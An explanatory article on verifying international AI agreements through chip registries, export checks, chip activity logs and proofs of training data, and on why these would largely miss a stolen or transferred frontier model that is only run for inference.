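# AI treaty verification by counting chips and training runs, and whether it would notice a stolen or transferred model

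## What a treaty on AI chips counts and what a copied model leaves to count

In arms control, verification means the inspections, records and measurements that each party to a treaty uses to check that the others are keeping it. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI, and the main drafts base verification on how many AI chips a party has and how much training it does on them. No such treaty is in force, and the work so far consists of draft texts, protocols, calculations and some early prototypes.

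Counting chips and training runs provides good evidence about who is building a powerful AI model, but it may be much poorer evidence about who has one, because a government, company or criminal group can steal a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) or receive it from someone else. A copied model here means a frontier model that its holder got by theft or transfer rather than by training it. Whether the proposed checks would reveal anything unusual about such a holder depends on exactly what they measure.

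### Weights, training and inference

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The computer picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can do it.

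Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. The developer first sets the weights to random numbers, then has the computer predict the next token in text where the actual next token is known. The computer measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model with broad abilities. Post-training is any further training after that first large run. It can be fine-tuning on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. Post-training needs existing weights to start from, which can be someone else's.

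The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many of these steps at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic typical of training. Since data centres hold chips of many makes and ages, treaty designers convert them into H100-equivalents. A thousand chips that each run at 40 per cent of an H100's speed count as 400 H100-equivalents.

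A rule of thumb links these quantities. For each token, inference takes about two operations per weight and training about six. Take a model with 500 billion weights. A reply of a thousand tokens costs about 10^15 operations, one second's work for a single H100 at full speed. Training the same model on 11.5 trillion tokens costs about 3.5 × 10^25, as much as 35 billion such replies. (Many current models use only part of their weights for any one token, which makes both figures smaller and leaves the ratio about where it was.)

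### Why the designs count chips

Chips are easier to inspect than software because they are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw electricity. They are also expensive. The best cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so ten thousand of them cost hundreds of millions. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI, and much of his answer concerns hardware. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New chips are therefore easier to track than those already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

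Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He takes his model treaty from a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. Under the draft, states would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, check that nobody used the chips for banned training, and track chip production so that new chips went only to such centres. They would also restrict research that made the FLOP limit easier to get round, and let one another inspect all of this.

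According to Barnett, the scheme works only as long as advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the limit stay harmless. Both conditions are becoming harder to meet, because developers are learning to spread a training run over many small sites and better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how fast that requirement falls range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At the low end, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 after three years; at the high end, it would take fewer than 170 after one. This wide range makes it hard to say how long any fixed limit would last, so Barnett expects a treaty to need restrictions on research to hold for more than a few months.

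Both conditions concern models that somebody has yet to train. Neither has any bearing on a model that exists already and changes hands.

### Ten thousand chips to train, a few to run

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a single cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it. He puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at about one terabyte in 2026. The GPU figures are round numbers drawn from earlier estimates, and developers of closed models seldom publish their models' size. Even if the figures were off by a factor of ten, training a model would still take roughly 100 times as many GPUs as running it.

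A terabyte of weights fits on one portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection. To run the model, the holder must fit the weights into the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so thirteen can hold them with a little left over for working memory. The later H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a single standard server with eight of them is just enough. Because an H200 is about as fast as an H100, both setups are below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that the 2025 draft sets for clusters outside monitored sites.

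The H100-equivalent measures speed, but someone holding a copied model first needs memory. A chip with a lot of memory and modest speed adds little to a party's total and may still hold a good part of a frontier model. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to counter training spread over many small sites. Such a cap would also hinder someone running a large model on a small cluster, though he doesn't give that as its purpose.

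Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or a million chip-days. Someone running a copy continuously on 16 H100s at the same intensity would take 171 years to use as much computation. A FLOP threshold for training runs would not apply to this activity anyway, since it is inference. Even if the threshold covered all computation, the holder would stay under it for several generations.

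Barnett's regime also permits inference on existing models, because he thinks these models are not catastrophically dangerous and because a treaty that shut down everybody's AI services would cost much more and win less support. He acknowledges that once a model exists that is dangerous in itself, or that can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, the parties would have to monitor inference too, down to the small clusters able to run the model. He thinks this may prove prohibitively difficult, and concludes that never training such a model is far easier. This is a persuasive argument about what to do first, but it offers no protection if such a model already exists when the treaty takes effect.

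A state with a copied model but only a few chips may not be able to make full use of it, which helps the verifier. One copy in memory can answer a number of requests at once, but running a thousand copies, for intelligence analysis or weapons design, for example, would take something like 13,000 H100s, a cluster as large as those used for training and as hard to hide. Some models also give better results when they run for longer on each problem, a practice known as inference scaling. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only with a great deal of inference scaling, the activity might be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored.

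### Theft, transfer and open release

Weights can reach a new holder in several ways, which differ in who might report the transfer. In a theft, an intruder copies the files over a network or an employee carries them out. A developer that discovers the theft has every reason to tell its government, but it may not discover it. Training a frontier model already places copies of the weights on many chips and saves further copies during the run. Barnett adds that an attacker might recover weights from the hardware through a side channel, a physical trace such as a chip's power consumption.

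When a company deliberately sells a model's weights, or a government shares them with an ally, there is no victim to report the transfer, and both parties have an interest in keeping it secret. As Barnett points out, the developer can also take weights off secure hardware much more easily than any outsider, so safeguards that would stop a thief may not stop the developer. If there are few recipients, authorities might still be able to prevent further spread, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that no recipient had made another copy, just as nobody can currently prove that a model has been deleted.

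The copied models at issue here are those stolen or privately transferred. Openly released models are excluded because thousands of people download the weights once a developer publishes them, so having a copy no longer suggests theft or a secret transfer. A treaty might forbid or punish such a release, but there would be no secret holder to find. Distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the outputs of another, is also excluded because the treaty designs already count training.

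### What it means to register a copied model

A verification design detects a copied model if its checks produce a different record for the party that has the copy than for an honest party. The honest party has the same declared chips and reports the same kinds of work, but has no copied model.

This standard is easy to meet. An inspector's note of 2,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse is enough, even if nobody ever learns which model ran on them or where it came from. But the record has to come from the treaty's own checks. In practice, a theft may well come to light through an intrusion alarm at the developer, a defector or an intercepted message, but these would work equally well without a chip treaty, so they don't count as successes of a treaty's design.

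How a design fares depends heavily on what the holder does with the model. Four situations cover the main possibilities.

1. Small undeclared use. The holder runs the model on a cluster below the treaty's size limit, such as the thirteen H100s above. The treaty does not oblige anyone to declare a cluster of this size, and universities, hospitals and firms have plenty of them, so the holder need not even break a rule about chips.

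2. Large undeclared use. The holder runs many copies on a hidden cluster above the limit. The cluster is itself a violation, whatever runs on it, and a design that finds hidden clusters would register this case without knowing anything about models.

3. Declared-site use. The holder runs the model in a declared site, a data centre that it has reported to the verifier and opened to monitoring, and reports the work as ordinary inference. The report is true. It becomes false only if the treaty also requires the party to say which model it is running and the party names another.

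4. Further training of the copied model. The holder changes the weights by post-training, for instance to remove the developer's safeguards or to add skill in some military field. This is training, which the designs do count, but it may take a very small fraction of the computation that went into the original, and regimes of the kind Barnett describes allow small training runs.

The first three situations differ in where the work takes place, which may be a small cluster, a hidden one or a declared site. The fourth, further training, is a different kind of work and may happen in any of these places. A criminal group will probably have the means only for the first situation, while a state can choose among all four and has the strongest reasons to want the second.

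### US–China talks at the end of 2026

Talks between the two leading AI powers have not reached the subject of verification. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with its next meeting due by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to the Chinese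 account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent spoke of a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these accounts describes a separate November session of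 the dialogue, an exchange of chip records or any inspection. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

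## Chip registries and the inspections that check them

A chip registry lists the identifier, owner and location of every AI chip an agreement covers. The parties supply the entries, so the list is of little use until somebody compares it with actual chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) worked out in detail how inspectors might do this, by adapting the methods they use to check declared stocks of uranium and missiles. The scheme is a test of feasibility, and Baker doesn't recommend it as policy. Its main strength is that most of its steps have close precedents in nuclear treaties that states have accepted.

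### From the factory to the scrapyard

Baker's hypothetical agreement would require states to ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip has a unique identifier and any other design features the parties agree on. States would tell an international organisation which chips and chipmaking machines they have and where, and keep this information current. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector who found racks of these chips anywhere else, such as in an office basement, could therefore identify a violation without knowing who owned them.

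Inspectors look for two violations: holding many cutting-edge chips at undeclared locations, and holding many chips that lack the required features, for example because somebody has tampered with them. "Many" means enough for a large training run, which Baker assumes would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year.

Registry entries start at the factory. Sensors on the chip-making machines count their output, monitors at the gates check what leaves, and auditors compare the factory's purchases of materials with its reported output. Cameras and GPS devices follow the chips in transit. At the end of a chip's life, inspectors watch its destruction, or the owner has to store it until it is obsolete. An owner could try to divert chips at any of these points, and Baker proposes at least two kinds of check against each route. Inspectors might also find diverted chips in use elsewhere, and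 insiders might report them. In total, Baker counts five or more layers of defence against large hidden stocks.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a registry might grow in stages out of existing US export controls. Belfield calls the result a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. First, chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a state-of-the-art AI chip. Reports from six companies (NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a minimal registry. This is plausible because these chips are rare, at about one in 400,000 of all chips by Belfield and colleagues' estimate.

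The next stage adds a chain of custody, which is a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip disappears, its latest holder is held responsible, so every company in the chain has a reason to vet its customers. Random audits of suppliers and data centres check the records. Later generations of chips would have built-in features such as location verification. In the final stage, members would refuse to sell large quantities of chips to any state that had not satisfied an international agency's safeguards. The 2025 draft agreement also requires a register, as part of its plan to gather chips into monitored sites.

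### What inspectors compare with the list

In what Baker calls a diversion detection inspection, the inspector picks identifiers at random from those reported at a site, the operator gives access to the corresponding chips, and the inspector confirms that they are there. In an undeclared item inspection, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, check some of their identifiers against the list of reported chips, and search areas that supposedly hold no chips. Colleagues watch the exits to keep staff from carrying chips from a room that inspectors haven't seen yet into one they have finished checking. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared floor plan to find hidden rooms, and they examine a random sample of chips for tampering.

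A storage company could still evade a check by claiming that it shipped the requested chip the day before. Baker suggests a minimum holding period to prevent this. If every chip had to stay at a site for some weeks after it arrived, inspectors could always ask for chips that must still be there.

### How many chips to check

Nobody can inspect every chip in a large registry, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose the registry lists N chips and k of them are missing from their listed places. If an inspector picks one entry at random, the chance that the chip is in place is 1 − k/N. If the inspector makes n independent picks, the chance that all of the chips are in place is (1 − k/N) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

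P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

With 100,000 registered chips, 500 missing and 300 inspected, this comes to about 78 per cent. Raising the number of inspected chips to 460 gives 90 per cent, and about 600 gives 95. (Real inspectors would not pick the same chip twice, so the true chance is very slightly higher.)

Baker uses the same formula the other way round, to find how many checks a given chance of detection requires:

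n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − k/N)

When the missing share is small and the target is 90 per cent, n is about 2.3 × N/k. A registry of a million chips with 5,000 missing needs the same 460 checks as the smaller example, because half a per cent of the chips are missing in both. If the registry grows and the number missing stays at 500, the number of checks grows in proportion to the registry.

Baker considered a deliberately extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips, far more than the industry makes, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A 90 per cent chance of detection would take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, examines about 140,000 items a year by Baker's estimate, plus 25,000 seals. Baker also assumed that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and estimated a loss of 0.006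 per cent of gross world product, three times the estimated loss from shutting down nuclear plants for inspection. Baker acknowledges that these figures are very rough, but most of the assumptions behind them push the cost up. Checking a registry looks affordable if the aim is to catch diversions of 10,000 chips or more.

Inspections are much less likely to detect the loss of a handful of chips. The copied model in the earlier example needed thirteen H100s. If somebody took thirteen chips from a registry of 100,000, inspecting 300 would reveal a gap about 4 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to check more than 16,000 chips, about one in six.

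The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which chips the inspectors will pick, and that an inspector can tell a working chip from a fake. A recent smuggling case in the United States casts doubt on the second assumption.

### Location checks on exported chips

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The indictment alleges that they shipped the real servers before an inspection and put non-working replicas in their place, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such deception makes sampling much less effective. If replicas fool inspectors four times out of five, the inspectors are only as likely to detect 500 missing chips as they would be to detect 100 without replicas,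 and the chance of detection in the example above falls from 78 per cent to 26 per cent.

The case appears in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026), which covers checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The checks would serve the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they could later support international agreements on AI. The ratings below are the authors' own judgements of how hard each check would be to evade, for opponents ranging from smuggling firms to well-funded groups with state backing.

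| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and obscure company structures |
| On-site inspection | High | Labour and cost; staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Medium | Staging and AI-generated video |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Needs a registry and trained staff to receive the chips |
| Location check by signal delay | High | No view of chips before they are installed and online |
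| Audit of computing sold to cloud customers | Medium | Customers can spread work over several providers |

The high rating for on-site inspection holds only if inspectors do more than read stickers, which could be on empty boxes. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to verify the credentials of the people they meet and test that the equipment works. A stronger check is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key built into it.

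Attestation also allows remote location checks. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip, the chip answers with its key, and the landmark times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. (A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, not a few microseconds late as Belfield writes.) Internet traffic is usually slower than the fibre limit, so someone with a dedicated high-speed line can make a chip look closer than it is. Someone who controls a landmark can falsify the timing. Dense networks of landmarks near likely smuggling routes would make both harder.

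Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which are small sums for the chip industry. But chips in crates or warehouses can't respond to a challenge, so the method misses chips diverted on the way to the customer.

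Random returns work without a network. The agency picks serial numbers from a registry and tells the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who has sold a chip abroad will struggle to get it back in time. The burden on honest owners is light, since data centres replace chips routinely. In a study of 1,056 GPUs at one US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 chips would record about 450 replacements a year, and a shortfall of thirteen could easily be due to late paperwork.

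Verifying an AI treaty by counting chips depends on a current list of chips, and the US government doesn't have one. Export filings show the total companies have shipped over the years, but not where the chips are now. Only a special class of approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would put some of these checks into law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December it was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every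 year for half a century.

Press accounts disagree about what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea reported that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes a passage that requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site count as such a mechanism, and the Commerce Department decides which kind to require. According to Eastland, the version attached to the defence bill still leaves a choice between location tracking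 and inventory monitoring.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice, so an owner could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The owner could also bring in borrowed chips for the day. The objection is sound, because the sampling formula gives no assurance about a site that has had time to prepare. How well the audits work will depend largely on the rules the Commerce Department writes.

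The feasibility of location tracking is now less in doubt. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, then said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But according to Eastland, Nvidia has since announced that it will require its neocloud customers (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track the location of their processors.

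Even a strong version of the law would fall well short of a treaty registry. It would cover only chips that leave the United States, and the reports would go to one government, whose main concern is smuggling to China.

### A copied model on registered chips

None of these checks is designed to detect the acquisition of a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, including satellite imaging, energy monitoring, customs data, inspections of data centres and chip factories, and location tracking. All ten are meant to detect unauthorised AI development, unauthorised data centres, or both. The paper lists detecting the unauthorised use of a finished model as future work.

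Their list includes inspections of AI developers, with interviews and reviews of records. An employee might mention a stolen model in an interview, but that would take luck, and a party that never trained the model might not have registered as a developer.

Judging by its design, a chip registry would not reveal a stolen or transferred model. Each entry records a chip's identifier, owner and location, none of which changes when the owner loads a copied model onto the chip. An inspector would find the right chip in the right rack, just as at the site of an honest party with the same hardware.

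Small undeclared use therefore leaves no trace if the holder already has the chips. A holder who needs thirteen more can buy them openly, and the registry records an ordinary sale. Use at a declared site doesn't change the registry either, and a diversion detection inspection there would confirm that the party was in compliance. Further training of a copied model also goes unrecorded, because a registry doesn't list what chips compute. Wasil and colleagues note that data centre inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs even to catch unauthorised training.

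Inspections are more likely to catch large undeclared use, provided the holder takes the chips from registered stock. If the roughly 13,000 H100s needed to run a thousand copies of a model were missing from a registry of a million, 300 random checks would find at least one missing chip about 98 per cent of the time. Inspectors would learn that someone had moved many chips, which is enough to flag the case. Chips that were never registered would not show up as missing, so inspectors would need other methods to find them.

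A state that obtains a copied model but has few chips may need to buy thousands. The purchase appears in the registry, and analysts may wonder why a country with no known frontier model wants so much computing power. But an honest state could buy the same chips to run an openly released model or rent out capacity, and its registry entries would be the same, so the purchase is at most a reason to ask questions.

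Belfield's agreement could do more at this point, because its members could refuse to sell the state more chips. That would limit how many copies of the model the state could run, even if nobody knew it had the model. Belfield expects such refusals to be effective because chips soon become outdated and a stockpile loses its value. This holds for a country trying to train at the frontier, which has to keep buying new chips. But a finished model will run as well on the same chips next year as it does today, so a state that already has enough of them would be far less affected by a cut-off.

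To make models harder to steal, Belfield would also require secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a chip that protect data from other software and from intruders. The enclaves would help on the developer's side, before a theft.

A thief may rent AI chips instead of owning them, in which case the registry lists the cloud company as the owner, not the thief. The audits of cloud providers that Avellar and Grunewald describe would come closer to detecting the thief, because the provider adds up the FLOP each customer uses and reports the totals twice a year. A customer who ran a copied model on 16 H100s for six months, at 40 per cent of full speed, would use about 10^23 FLOP. That is about a 350th of the training run in the earlier example, and might fall below the threshold that Avellar and Grunewald suggest setting for the audits. They acknowledge that export controls in general have a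 similar limit, because some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take exceptional amounts of computing power.

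## Chips that log what they train

A chip registry lists where chips are but not what they compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep a partial record of the models they train. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind presented in 2022.) The aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The scheme excludes consumer devices, and developers should be able to keep their models, data and methods confidential.

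The chips' logs cover a model's weights, which are what a thief takes, so the scheme might detect a copied model directly, which a registry cannot do. Detection would depend on how much of the chips' work their owners have to explain.

### From snapshot to re-run

At intervals, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, takes a weight snapshot by reading the weights in the chip's memory and computing a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short string computed from data of any length. The same weights always give the same hash, a change to a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

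Hashes keep the log small as well as confidential. If 100,000 H100 chips each took a snapshot every ten days, a month's hashes would take up about 10 megabytes, at the usual 32 bytes each. Full copies of their memory would take up 24 million gigabytes.

Inspectors then pick a random sample of chips and read their logs. To account for the hashes, the owner supplies a training transcript, which consists of the training data, the code, the settings and the intermediate weights saved during the run. Developers already save such intermediate weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume a run after a fault. The inspectors hash the weights that the owner presents and compare the result with the log. A match proves that these weights were in that chip's memory. (In a large run each chip holds only a slice of the model, so the owner also has to show which slice was where.)

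A match doesn't prove that the weights came from the training the owner describes. To test this, the verifier re-runs parts of the transcript. It loads one checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compares its result with the owner's. The two never agree exactly, because small differences in the order of the arithmetic lead to different rounding. The cleverhans blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) explains how an earlier scheme allows for this. The verifier sets a threshold about a hundred times smaller than the usual distance between two models trained separately on the same data with the same settings. If the gap is larger than the threshold, somebody probably made up the step.

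Re-running requires access to a developer's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle establish facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but Shavit considered them too slow for large training runs. He suggested that the two sides do the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

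The logs don't help if an owner trains on chips that inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore adds a directory of chip owners, which authorities would build by tracking chips from the factory onwards, as in a chip registry. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The directory is meant to keep anyone from amassing a large number of untracked chips. The scheme doesn't depend on accounting for every chip, which would be much harder.

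The design assumes that training a dangerous model takes many specialised chips, that owners cannot alter the firmware without leaving traces, and that the two sides can find a cluster they both trust. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) discusses a threat that Barnett also raised, that training runs could be spread over many small sites. Chip logs are less exposed to this threat than methods that look for large buildings, provided the directory includes the chips in small server rooms. Inspectors draw their sample from that directory, and a chip in a small server room logs the same hashes as one in a giant data centre.

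### How often the chips log

Shavit's worked example assumes 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a 30-day inspection period and a target detection probability of 90 per cent. At that rate, a chip that spends the whole period on one training run logs about three snapshots.

The sampling formula for registry checks applies here with one change. A sampled chip reveals a run only if the firmware took a snapshot while the chip was working on it. If snapshots come at random moments, a chip that spends d days on the run logs it at least once with probability

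q = 1 − e^(−0.1d)

which is 95 per cent for 30 days and 26 per cent for three. With N chips in the directory and k of them on the run, the number of chips to inspect for a chance P of detection is

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − qk/N)

With 100,000 chips and a target of 90 per cent, a run that occupies 10,000 chips for the month needs a sample of only 24, and a run on 1,000 chips needs about 240. These samples are small compared with the tens of thousands of checks in Baker's extreme registry case, so such sparse logging is enough for large runs.

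A developer can't hide a run by spreading it over more chips for a shorter time. The expected number of snapshots depends on the total chip-days, so the million-chip-day run in the earlier example leaves about 100,000 hashes however the developer divides it. A run on 10,000 chips for three days is easier to catch than one on 1,000 chips for thirty days, because the hashes are spread over more chips.

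The timing matters too. Owners must not be able to predict a snapshot, or they could clear the memory beforehand and reload it afterwards.

### What a training history proves

Shavit defined the problem of telling a true transcript from a false one but left its solution to later work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed much of it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They use the term proof of training data for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. With high probability, the procedure must accept a true transcript and reject every false one that an opponent could feasibly compute. They don't claim to have proved that their own procedure meets this standard, but they offer practical tests and invite others to break them.

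The most important test for copied models checks that the run began from random weights that the developer was not free to choose. The developer hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes, adds a short number of its own and hashes the result to get a seed. Public procedures turn the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing one bit of one document completely changes both. The verifier can repeat the calculation from the data, or from the hashes alone, and reject the transcript if the starting weights don't match.

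Someone with a copied model has its final weights but not a starting point from which training would produce them, and Choi and colleagues argue that they have almost no chance of finding one. The units within each layer of a neural network can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them, so the chance of ending at the copied model's arrangement is negligible. The argument is informal and assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which isn't true of every network. Choi and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

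Another test uses a habit of neural networks. During training, a model becomes unusually good for a while at predicting the text that it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of an item = average loss on held-out data − loss on the item

where loss is the size of the model's prediction errors and held-out data are documents that the developer kept out of training. If a transcript is true, memorisation of each batch of data should jump at the checkpoint that follows it and then fade slowly. A verifier can look for this pattern at every checkpoint without any retraining, and then re-run only the stretches that look suspicious, plus a few that it picks at random.

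Checking 1 per cent of the data in this way takes four sets of loss calculations, each using about a third of the compute needed to train on the same items. That is 4 × 1/3 × 1 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent of the compute for the original run. For the run of a million chip-days, 1,000 H100s would need about 13 days. If the developer had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each stretch between two of them that the verifier re-ran would take another 1,000 chip-days.

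### The experiments

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released the exact order of the training data.

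The memorisation pattern appeared in every model tested. It was clearer in larger models, where a sample of 0.1 per cent of the data could be enough to reveal it. In the smallest Pythia model, it weakened towards the end of training. The pattern may therefore also be clear in frontier models, which are far larger, but the study did not test any.

The researchers then made false reports about their own runs. When a transcript listed data that the model had never seen, the memorisation test detected even small omissions in GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models, but it was unreliable for the smallest. The test could not detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier can't look for documents it doesn't know about. But the weights changed more than usual in the affected segment, and re-running the segment confirmed that the declared data could not have produced the result. This worked with as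 little as 5 per cent extra data from a different source, in this case program code.

Researchers have produced false training histories that passed some earlier schemes, but Choi and colleagues report that their tests catch every published faking method that works at scale. They acknowledge that the tests can miss small additions of data and small direct changes to the weights, though neither would help someone who has to invent the whole history of a frontier model.

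A wider gap is that the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It requires the developer to fix the data before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during the run. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, so an honest developer could prove a current model's long pretraining run but might have no proof of its last stage. The partial proof would still clearly distinguish the developer from a party with no training history for the model.

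Proof of training data also can't reveal a hidden model. Choi and colleagues compare it to the inspections of missile launchers under the New START treaty, in which one side examines what the other has declared. The verifier can ask about a model only if the owner discloses it or something else draws attention to it. In Shavit's scheme, the chip log would give the verifier a reason to ask.

### Weights that the owner did not train

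If an inspector reads the log of a randomly chosen chip and one of the hashes comes from a copied model, the result depends on which snapshots the owner has to explain.

If every snapshot needs a transcript, a copied model stands out because its holder can present weights that match the hash but doesn't have the training data, checkpoints or seed. The inspector doesn't have to recognise the model or know it was stolen. Altering the weights wouldn't help, because the altered weights would have no training history of their own.

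If the rules exempt inference, the holder of a stolen or transferred model can tell the inspector that the chip was only running a finished model. This is true, and an honest operator would say the same about its own chips. The log supports the answer because the hash of the weights stays the same when a finished model runs but changes at every training step, so the inspector has no reason to ask further.

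Shavit's text supports the exemption. His scheme is meant to catch training runs that break the rules, and he lists copied models among the things outside its scope. A party that runs a copied model without training anything therefore does nothing that the scheme, as he presents it, is supposed to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that most of them likewise deal with training, and that the literature has no comprehensive framework for governing inference.

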